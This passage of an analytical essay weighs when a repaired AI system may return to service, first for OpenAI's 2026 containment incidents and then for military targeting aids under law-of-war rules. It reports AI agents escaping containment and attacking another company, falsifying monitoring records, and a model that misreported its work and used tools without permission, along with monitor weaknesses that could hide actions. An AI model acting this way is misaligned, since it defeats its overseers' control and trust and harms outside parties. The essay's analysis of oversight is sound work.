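The calculation assumes that OpenAI would notice every incident, but in May and June it saw signs of trouble and did not recognise them. If OpenAI would have noticed only half the incidents in an unrepaired system, but all of them in a repaired one because of better monitoring, the chance that the repair worked falls only to 57%. Better monitoring can make a system's record look worse even when the system has improved.

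OpenAI appears to have responded faster in September than in July. In July, the alert that led to the agents' discovery came 11 days after they regained internet access. In September, by The Tribune's dates, the pause began on the day of the incident. This suggests that some of the August changes helped, though one quickly discovered incident can't show how many others went unnoticed.

The failed repair in early July is a clearer case and would be hard to attribute to bad luck. Agents in the same test got out through the same service within about a day of the restart, and some then attacked another company.

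### The October restart

The September pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days. OpenAI announced this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The public therefore could not examine the evidence until three weeks after the restart.

OpenAI's main evidence came from red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of the research environment. They sometimes escaped from isolated machines and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. This was a much harder test than the three failed connections in July, because the agents were trying to get out and sometimes did.

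According to The Tribune, OpenAI found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors detecting it. This doesn't rule out routes that are difficult to exploit or that the monitors would detect. Finding several flaws also suggests that there are others.

A developer can estimate how many flaws remain by having two teams search separately. If one team finds 10 flaws, the other finds 8, and 4 of the flaws were found by both, then the second team found 40% of the flaws the first team did. If it also found about 40% of all the flaws, there are about 20 in total. The two teams have found 14 of them, so about 6 remain. This estimate will usually be too low, because both teams are likely to miss the flaws that are hardest to find.

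OpenAI also removed much of the opportunity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the responsible approach for now is to train its most advanced models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not have finished their safety training, so it makes sense to rely on containment at that stage. But months of training without incident in a closed environment are weak evidence of what a model will do when a customer gives it a browser. OpenAI requires another safety review before a model moves to the next stage, and that review should assess how the model behaves with such access.

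### Monitoring after the restart

Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flagged something worrying, and staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. An hour can be too long, since on 11 July agents shared Hugging Face's credentials 26 minutes after first obtaining its internal data. OpenAI's claim about catching the activity a day ahead matters because an earlier warning would have left more time.

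OpenAI has since tightened this. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes an automatic stop if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research work, OpenAI can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, not counting the time it takes someone to notice the problem.

Much of the monitoring relies on the model's written reasoning. Fortune (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, a senior OpenAI researcher, acknowledged that this reasoning may not reveal a model's real aims. He said the company trains its models in a way that makes them less likely to learn to hide those aims. OpenAI's system also inspects the model's internal activity and its actions, which should catch some of what the reasoning leaves out.

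Agents may also interfere with the records. METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the July records it evaluated. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported several further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Since monitoring is a large part of OpenAI's case for restarting, an outside check of those patches would be more useful than another account of what happened in July.

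Since July, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity involving its agents. It is hard to judge the repair from this number without knowing how many incidents happened before each restart and how many agents were running.

### A model that failed its tests

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the new model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had done. She said it was also more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. The blogger thezvi quotes the interview in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI said GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the models it had paused after the September incident.

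The decision shows that OpenAI's tests can stop a release, even an expensive one. It also shows that one version's good results guarantee little about the next. On 1 September, OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date and particularly praised how well it stayed within its permissions. Within weeks, its successor did worse in that respect.

OpenAI hopes to train the same underlying model further for future releases. If it trains the model to avoid the failures it has just found, it will need new cases to test the next version.

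### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from industries in which accidents can be catastrophic. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI aspires to full safety cases, but doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as models become more capable. By November, it said it had introduced safety cases.

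A safety case might have prevented the restart on 7 July. To argue that the agents could no longer reach the internet, OpenAI would have had to explain why they couldn't find another route through the same service. Somebody would then probably have asked why the agents had been attacking the service, and the team that noticed the message board in May could have answered.

Whether a safety case works as a condition for restarting depends on who can reject it. OpenAI says its internal safety group may review its decisions, with oversight by the board committee. Zinner asks whether the company that lost control of a model should decide alone when to try again. An outside reviewer would have less reason to accept a weak argument to keep training on schedule.

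### Anthropic's argument against a pause

Anthropic took a different position in August. It said that its most capable models did not need a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This argument is reasonable in principle, because a pause does not repair anything by itself and mainly delays useful research if the safeguards already work. But on 31 August, Anthropic reported that it had halted some evaluations and paused some training environments. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* described a split between the two companies, but they were closer in practice than it suggested.

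OpenAI gave a detailed account of what caused its July incident, with some evidence to support it. Anthropic admitted that its audits had not led it to expect such severe misbehaviour, which raises the separate question of why its tests missed the danger. The admission also weakens the case for carrying on, because confidence in existing safeguards rests partly on such audits.

Both companies responded with tests for the behaviour in question. OpenAI published results for two models on its test. Anthropic could make a similar comparison by running the tests it added on the models that misbehaved and on their successors.

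Outside checks and monitoring matter even more for Anthropic's argument than for OpenAI's. OpenAI could cite a period in which it had stopped the risky work and changed its systems. A developer that keeps its models running because it considers its safeguards sufficient needs continuous evidence, preferably from outside the company, that the safeguards work and that staff follow them.

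## Who should carry the burden of proof in combat

When OpenAI kept its large training run on hold until new safeguards were in place, it put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to restart. Anthropic argued in August that its models needed no pause, which left the burden with those who wanted one. Unlike either company, a combat crew may be under fire while the decision is made, with its targeting aid switched off, and this changes the argument about who should carry the burden.

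Courts decide who must prove a case (the burden of proof) separately from how strong the proof must be (the standard of proof). A prosecutor and a homeowner suing over a broken fence both carry the burden, but the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while the homeowner need only show that the claim is more likely true than not. An armed force could likewise require the developer to prove that the fix works but accept fairly modest proof.

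Arguments about repaired weapons often confuse how much proof is needed with who should provide it. If lives depend on a system, that is a reason to accept weaker proof, but it doesn't show that sceptics, who can't see inside the system, should have to provide that proof.

### How sure is sure enough

A commander deciding whether to return the aid can make two mistakes. One is to use an aid that still has the flaw, at a loss of *Lf*. The other is to withhold an aid that is now sound, at a loss of *Lw*. Both losses compare what happens with what the right choice would have brought, so *Lf* is how much worse things go with a flawed aid than with none. If *q* is the chance that the flaw persists, the expected losses are:

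- *q* × *Lf* for returning the aid
- (1 − *q*) × *Lw* for withholding it

Returning it is better when the first is smaller than the second, which means

*q* < *Lw* / (*Lw* + *Lf*)

If using a flawed aid for a month would be 19 times as bad as going without a sound one for a month, the commander should return the aid to service only when the chance that it is still flawed is below 5%. If it would be 99 times as bad, the chance must be below 1%.

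Bayesian updating turns these limits into numbers of clean exposures. As before, suppose that the fix either cut the failure rate from 1% to 0.1% or did nothing:

| *Lf* to *Lw* | Highest acceptable chance that the flaw persists | Clean exposures needed, starting from a 50% belief in the fix | Starting from a 20% belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 20% | 154 | 307 |
| 19 to 1 | 5% | 326 | 479 |
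| 99 to 1 | 1% | 508 | 661 |

The burden of proof depends on how likely a crew thinks it is, before seeing any evidence, that the fix worked. A crew that puts the chance at only 20% needs 153 more failure-free encounters with protected vehicles than a crew that starts undecided. For a unit that meets 50 such vehicles a month, that adds about three months.

Nobody can say exactly how many times worse one loss is than the other, but if two officers' estimates differ by a factor of five, the number of clean exposures they require will differ by only about 180. The assumed failure rate after a poor fix can matter more. If a poor fix would have halved the rate to 0.5% instead of leaving it at 1%, it would take 734 clean exposures to move from even odds to 19 to 1 that the fix is good.

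The formula also assumes that the decision is final. If the crew can run the aid on the live feed without acting on its output, they lose little by waiting another week and gain more evidence, so waiting may be worthwhile even after the chance of a flaw has dropped just below the limit.

### The case for making the aid's supporters prove it

The argument for keeping the aid off until someone proves that it works has four premises:

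1. A flawed aid does harm that nobody can undo.
2. The people who would suffer that harm never agreed to the risk.
3. The developer knows far more about the aid than anyone else.
4. The aid has already broken the rule, which is evidence that it may do so again.

The first premise relies on wrongly withholding a sound aid being easier to reverse than wrongly trusting a faulty one. A commander can restore the aid the next day but can't undo a shell hitting an ambulance. However, the deaths of soldiers because the aid was off are also irreversible. The premise is therefore strongest when working without the aid means more time and effort for the crew, and much weaker when it means more deaths.

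The patients in the ambulance didn't consent to this risk and gain nothing from the aid's speed, while the crew gains a lot and bears little of the risk. People tend to underweight risks that fall on others, so a crew that sets its own loss ratio may set it too low. Putting the burden of proof on the crew's side partly corrects for this. But civilians may benefit too, if the aid is helping to defend their town, and some of the soldiers may be conscripts who didn't consent either.

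The premise about information is probably the most persuasive, because it holds whatever the losses are. The developer has the training data, the failed cases and the list of fixes that didn't work, all of which a sceptical crew member would need to prove that the aid is still flawed. A developer with good results also has every reason to show them, so failing to produce any when asked is evidence against the aid. This premise gives the developer a duty to produce evidence but no right to judge it. It also gives little reason to put the burden on a commander who wants the aid back, because the commander may know no more than the sceptics do.

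A defender of the aid can answer the fourth premise by pointing out that the old version made the four bad recommendations. That is a good answer if somebody has shown that the fix removed their cause, but this is usually the point in dispute. Until then, the crew has reason to start with less confidence in the aid than it had before the failure. The crew should base the standard of proof on the losses and not also raise it because of the violation, since that would count the same four cases twice.

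### The case against

Crews without an aid also attack the wrong vehicles. Suppose a tired crew working alone would select as targets 2% of the protected vehicles it meets, and the unrepaired aid selects 1%. Keeping the aid off would then double the rate of wrongful attacks, even if the fix did nothing. In the formula, *Lf* would be negative, and no amount of doubt about the fix would justify withholding the aid. But armed forces rarely know the human rate, so anyone who relies on this argument should have to supply a figure for it.

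The comparison should also include the number of targets, because an aid can greatly increase it. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that US Central Command used Claude, through Palantir's Maven software, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days. Suppose a crew alone would meet 100 protected vehicles and wrongly pick 2, while a crew with the aid would meet 500 and wrongly pick 5. The aid would halve the error rate but more than double the number of victims. The extra strikes may shorten the war, but that would need a separate argument.

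Collecting 326 clean exposures also takes six and a half months at 50 protected vehicles a month. If the aid was sound all along, the crew's caution will have left soldiers without its protection during that time. Twenty such crews running the same version could shorten the delay to about ten days by pooling their records.

A harder objection is that combat may never supply the data, since often nobody can establish afterwards what a vehicle was, and a burden that no developer could meet would amount to a ban. Requiring proof of a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 would have that effect, but a force that plans for it could collect data on a few hundred exposures. If the evidence can't be obtained, moving the burden to the sceptics would only bring the aid back without anyone knowing whether it works.

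Finally, a force that tests its AI for six months may face an enemy that doesn't test at all. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine of April 2026, as NDTV reports, warns that the speed of war and adversaries' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems". But an enemy can also exploit haste. In a June letter to the defence secretary, the US senator Gallego (2026) warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to deliberately cause friendly fire or civilian deaths, because the United States could then lose its bases and overflight rights in allied countries. An aid known to confuse ambulances with army trucks would be a likely target for such manipulation.

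### An interceptor and an aid that selects people

Both cases look different when the system changes. Suppose an automatic gun that defends a base against rockets and drones once fired on a marked medical helicopter. The developer has changed the gun, but nobody yet knows whether the change worked.

Suppose attacks on the base would kill 8 people a month without the gun, and the gun stops every attack whether or not it is flawed. A flawed gun has a 10% chance each month of shooting down a helicopter with 10 people on board, so it kills one person a month on average. Even a gun that is certainly flawed therefore saves a net seven lives a month. A commander who counts each helicopter death five times, because he thinks killing protected people is much worse than failing to save soldiers, would still switch it on.

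In a quiet sector, where attacks would kill one person every five months, the same gun is harder to justify. A flawed gun would take 1 life a month and save 0.2, for a net loss of 0.8. Withholding a sound gun would lose 0.2. The formula gives a limit of 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8), so the commander should return the gun only if the chance of a persisting flaw is below 20%. The burden of proof can stay with the developer in both sectors, but under heavy attack the commander can wait for less proof and may have to decide without any.

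Even then, the commander should limit the risk to medical flights when switching the gun on. The base knows when most of these flights are due, and the gun's crew can hold fire while one is approaching.

Suppose an aid that picks out individual fighters from drone video has recommended attacking men who were surrendering. Their protection depends on what they are doing, which can change in seconds, and there may be no emblem to identify them. *Lf* is large, while *Lw* is often modest because the crew can usually still choose targets without the aid, only more slowly.

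A clean record is also much weaker evidence here. After a strike, a reviewer may see a body near a rifle and record the dead person as a fighter. If reviewers notice only one wrongful choice in ten, 300 apparently clean exposures lower the chance that the fix did nothing from 50% to 43%. To lower it to 5%, the crew would need about 3,270 exposures, instead of the 326 needed if reviewers noticed every wrongful choice. The argument that combat can't supply the data is quite strong for this aid, but it is a reason not to use the aid. The developer would do better to stage exercises in which actors surrender, fall wounded or pick up tools, since the testers would know what each person was doing.

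A unit that is about to be overrun might reasonably accept more risk from an AI system than it otherwise would. Approval should depend on the use as well as the type of system, so approval for defending a position shouldn't carry over to searching a village.

### Giving back part of the job

Commanders can restrict the aid to the conditions in which its flaw does the least harm, rather than use it fully or not at all. This restriction lowers *Lf* more than *Lw*.

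In the example with easy and difficult conditions, the unrepaired aid failed in 1.8% of difficult cases and 0.2% of easy ones, with half of its cases in each group. Limiting it to easy cases would remove nine-tenths of the expected failures but give up half of the use. If the losses from failure and from withholding the aid shrink in proportion, their ratio falls from 19 to 1 to 3.8 to 1, and the highest acceptable chance that the flaw persists rises from 5% to about 21%. Starting from even odds, a crew would then need 148 clean exposures under ordinary mixed conditions instead of 326.

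However, someone must be able to apply the restriction. A crew can easily limit the aid to daylight, but not to situations where every ambulance has a visible emblem, because if the aid has mistaken an unmarked ambulance for a truck, nothing on the screen shows that the rule has been broken. The crew could instead narrow what the aid does. The aid might mark every vehicle it detects without recommending any, or hold each recommendation until a second sensor or someone outside the crew has confirmed it.

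Good results under a restriction don't justify lifting it. A hundred clean exposures at noon are weak evidence of what the aid will do at dusk. The unit can collect better evidence by running the aid at dusk without showing the crew its output.

*An Ethical Adaptor* (Arkin and Ulam, 2009) describes a prototype of a military robot that restricts its own use of weapons. After a strike, the software compares the actual harm to civilians and buildings with the estimate made before firing. If the harm was worse than expected, the software raises a number called "guilt". As this number passes set thresholds, the software switches off successive groups of weapons. The number doesn't fall during the mission, and people review what happened before the robot gets its weapons back.

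The adaptor puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to restore the permissions, and it takes effect before anyone can make excuses. "Guilt" is best read as the name of a counter. The method has two weaknesses for the targeting aid. It depends on an accurate account of the damage, so it would not react to a strike on an ambulance that everyone had recorded as a truck. It also compares harm with a forecast, so a strike that did terrible but correctly predicted harm would not raise the counter, and something else has to stop such strikes beforehand. The adaptor does not fix the cause of the failure, but it gives people time to do so.

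### What the law of war requires

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, covers weapons both before they are used and at each attack. Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This puts a burden on the state that wants the weapon. But the article doesn't define when a modified weapon counts as new, and each state reviews its own weapons without having to publish the result. One country might therefore conduct a new legal review of a retrained AI aid while another doesn't.

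Article 57 requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian or specially protected, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is. They have this duty whether or not the developer has proved that its fix works. What a crew knows about the aid also affects what it can reasonably be expected to check. Before the four failures, a crew might have had some excuse for trusting the aid to recognise ambulances. Afterwards, a crew that had time for a second look and didn't take one would find it hard to claim that it had done everything feasible.

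Article 50 of the protocol requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt, so the burden of proof in each attack is on the side that wants to fire. None of these articles sets an acceptable failure rate or a required number of tests. The United States signed the protocol but has not ratified it, so its own directive matters more to an American crew.

### Directive 3000.09

The U.S. Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapon systems requires a legal review whenever the armed services modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, so reviewers don't have to decide whether the modified weapon counts as new. Under Section 3, testers check later changes "to ensure that critical safety features have not been degraded". They must look for new operating states, meaning new conditions the system can be in, and the Pentagon's test office can order extra tests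 of each one. If a change affects how the system moves between states, the whole system may need operational testing again.

These rules have a gap when applied to a repaired aid. They mainly require a regression test, which would show that the fix broke nothing else but not that it worked. They also suit software whose modes engineers can list. Retraining could completely change how an aid treats ambulances without changing modes such as searching, tracking and standby. A conscientious tester would test the new behaviour anyway, and the directive's general requirement for realistic testing supports that.

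Autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further action by an operator, generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A changed version may need both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures are substantially different. For example, if the enemy began moving ammunition in ambulances, that alone might require a new review, even if the software stayed the same.

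The directive exempts some weapons from the senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, don't need it. These include systems that point out and prioritise potential targets, so the targeting aid may qualify if the Pentagon treats it as part of a weapon system. In that case the testing rules would cover the aid, but the three officials would not review it. The directive also exempts supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against urgent or massed attacks, provided that they are meant to engage equipment and not people. This fits the interceptor, where delay can be deadly. But the exemption depends on the intended target, and a weapon may hit something else, as when a Patriot meant to hit missiles shot down a Tornado with two people aboard.

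The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch criticises both this power and the directive's wording. The 2012 version sought to "ensure" that systems were robust, while the 2023 version calls for "sufficient confidence", a phrase that appears in it six times. "Ensure" is the stronger word, but no test can make failure impossible, and people can at least specify how much confidence they require. The directive gives no figure, but under it testing should meet a standard consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, which is close to the reasoning behind the loss threshold.

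It is hard to judge how the senior review works in practice. Human Rights Watch cites a Congressional Research Service report, last updated in November 2022, according to which no weapon was known to have gone through it. At a briefing in January 2023, an official declined to discuss individual weapons.

### What changed in the United States in 2026

In January, the Pentagon released an AI strategy that set up a Barrier Removal Board. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the board can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that are not in statute. Directive 3000.09 is department policy rather than statute, so the board could in principle waive its testing rules. The strategy also calls for adopting the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of their release. A unit that meets 50 protected vehicles a month would learn little about a rare failure in that time.

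Kane and Chaudhry support much of this programme and think many of the old barriers are overdue for removal. They object on practical grounds that rushed testing can defeat the purpose of rapid adoption, because operators learn not to trust a model and stop using it if nobody has worked out how it fails.

The April doctrine could shift the burden of proof within each attack. It describes current practice as having a "human in the loop", where a person initiates each action, and looks ahead to systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. A crew that runs out of time now doesn't attack, but an attack initiated by AI would go ahead unless somebody stopped it. An aid that is wrong about one ambulance in a hundred would then be far more dangerous, even with the same software. The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and the Pentagon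 told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, orders agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and also to make sure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, with testing to support this. Kane and Chaudhry point out that it names no office to carry out the second order and directs no money to it.

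Two of its provisions affect repairs. The first requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. That should stop a developer from quietly sending out a patch and would help investigators keep the old version. The second requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable such a system. A developer that discovered its aid was still picking ambulances as targets could warn the Pentagon but could not switch the aid off. The government would decide whether to do that, and would need people able to judge the warning.

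There may be few clean exposures on record. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The division responsible for the department's guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but without monitoring there would be no record of clean exposures to use as evidence.

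The memorandum's deadline for updating Directive 3000.09 passed on 3 September, and annual reviews are to follow. Gallego asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including friendly fire caused by decision-support systems' targeting recommendations, which the 2023 text may not cover. No replacement appears to have become public by early December. One may still exist, since the Pentagon approved its targeting doctrine without announcing it. A crew would need to ask its legal advisers which version applies.

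Plans to field autonomous weapons have firmer dates. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a new command for drones and other autonomous systems is to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027.

Congress may put some limits into law, and the Barrier Removal Board could not waive those. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a defence bill that a Senate committee approved on 10 June. The bill emphasises human judgment and responsibility, while urging the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

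The burden of proof has changed most clearly for weapons used against drones. A memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September requires commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. An official who refuses a request must sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force. If testing indicates low or manageable risk, officials are to give interim, conditional or time-limited approval while the longer paperwork continues. Hegseth reissued the memo in November as a "corrected copy", according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

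For an interceptor under heavy attack, this largely follows from the loss threshold. Time-limited approval is also a sensible form of partial return, as long as it does expire. The policy is weakest after a failure, because the services cannot repeat a safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. A repaired interceptor is better read as having a new configuration, which would allow the review to go ahead. Otherwise, a developer could argue that its fix only removes a risk and so needs no new review, even though a review is partly meant to find out whether the fix has created one.

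### British and NATO rules

Britain is a party to Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 binds it directly. Its military rules on AI, issued in November 2024 as Joint Service Publication 936, call for "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Wider British policy refers to "meaningful human control", achieved through human involvement that suits the context. NATO's principles, revised in July 2024, require appropriate judgment and care, and clear human responsibility.

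These phrases describe how much people should be involved but don't specify how much evidence a repaired system needs. A British crew could keep a person in charge of every decision to fire and still not know whether its aid has stopped picking ambulances as targets. That person would need to know this to decide how carefully to check its choices, particularly in an alliance, where the aid may belong to one country and the ambulance to another.
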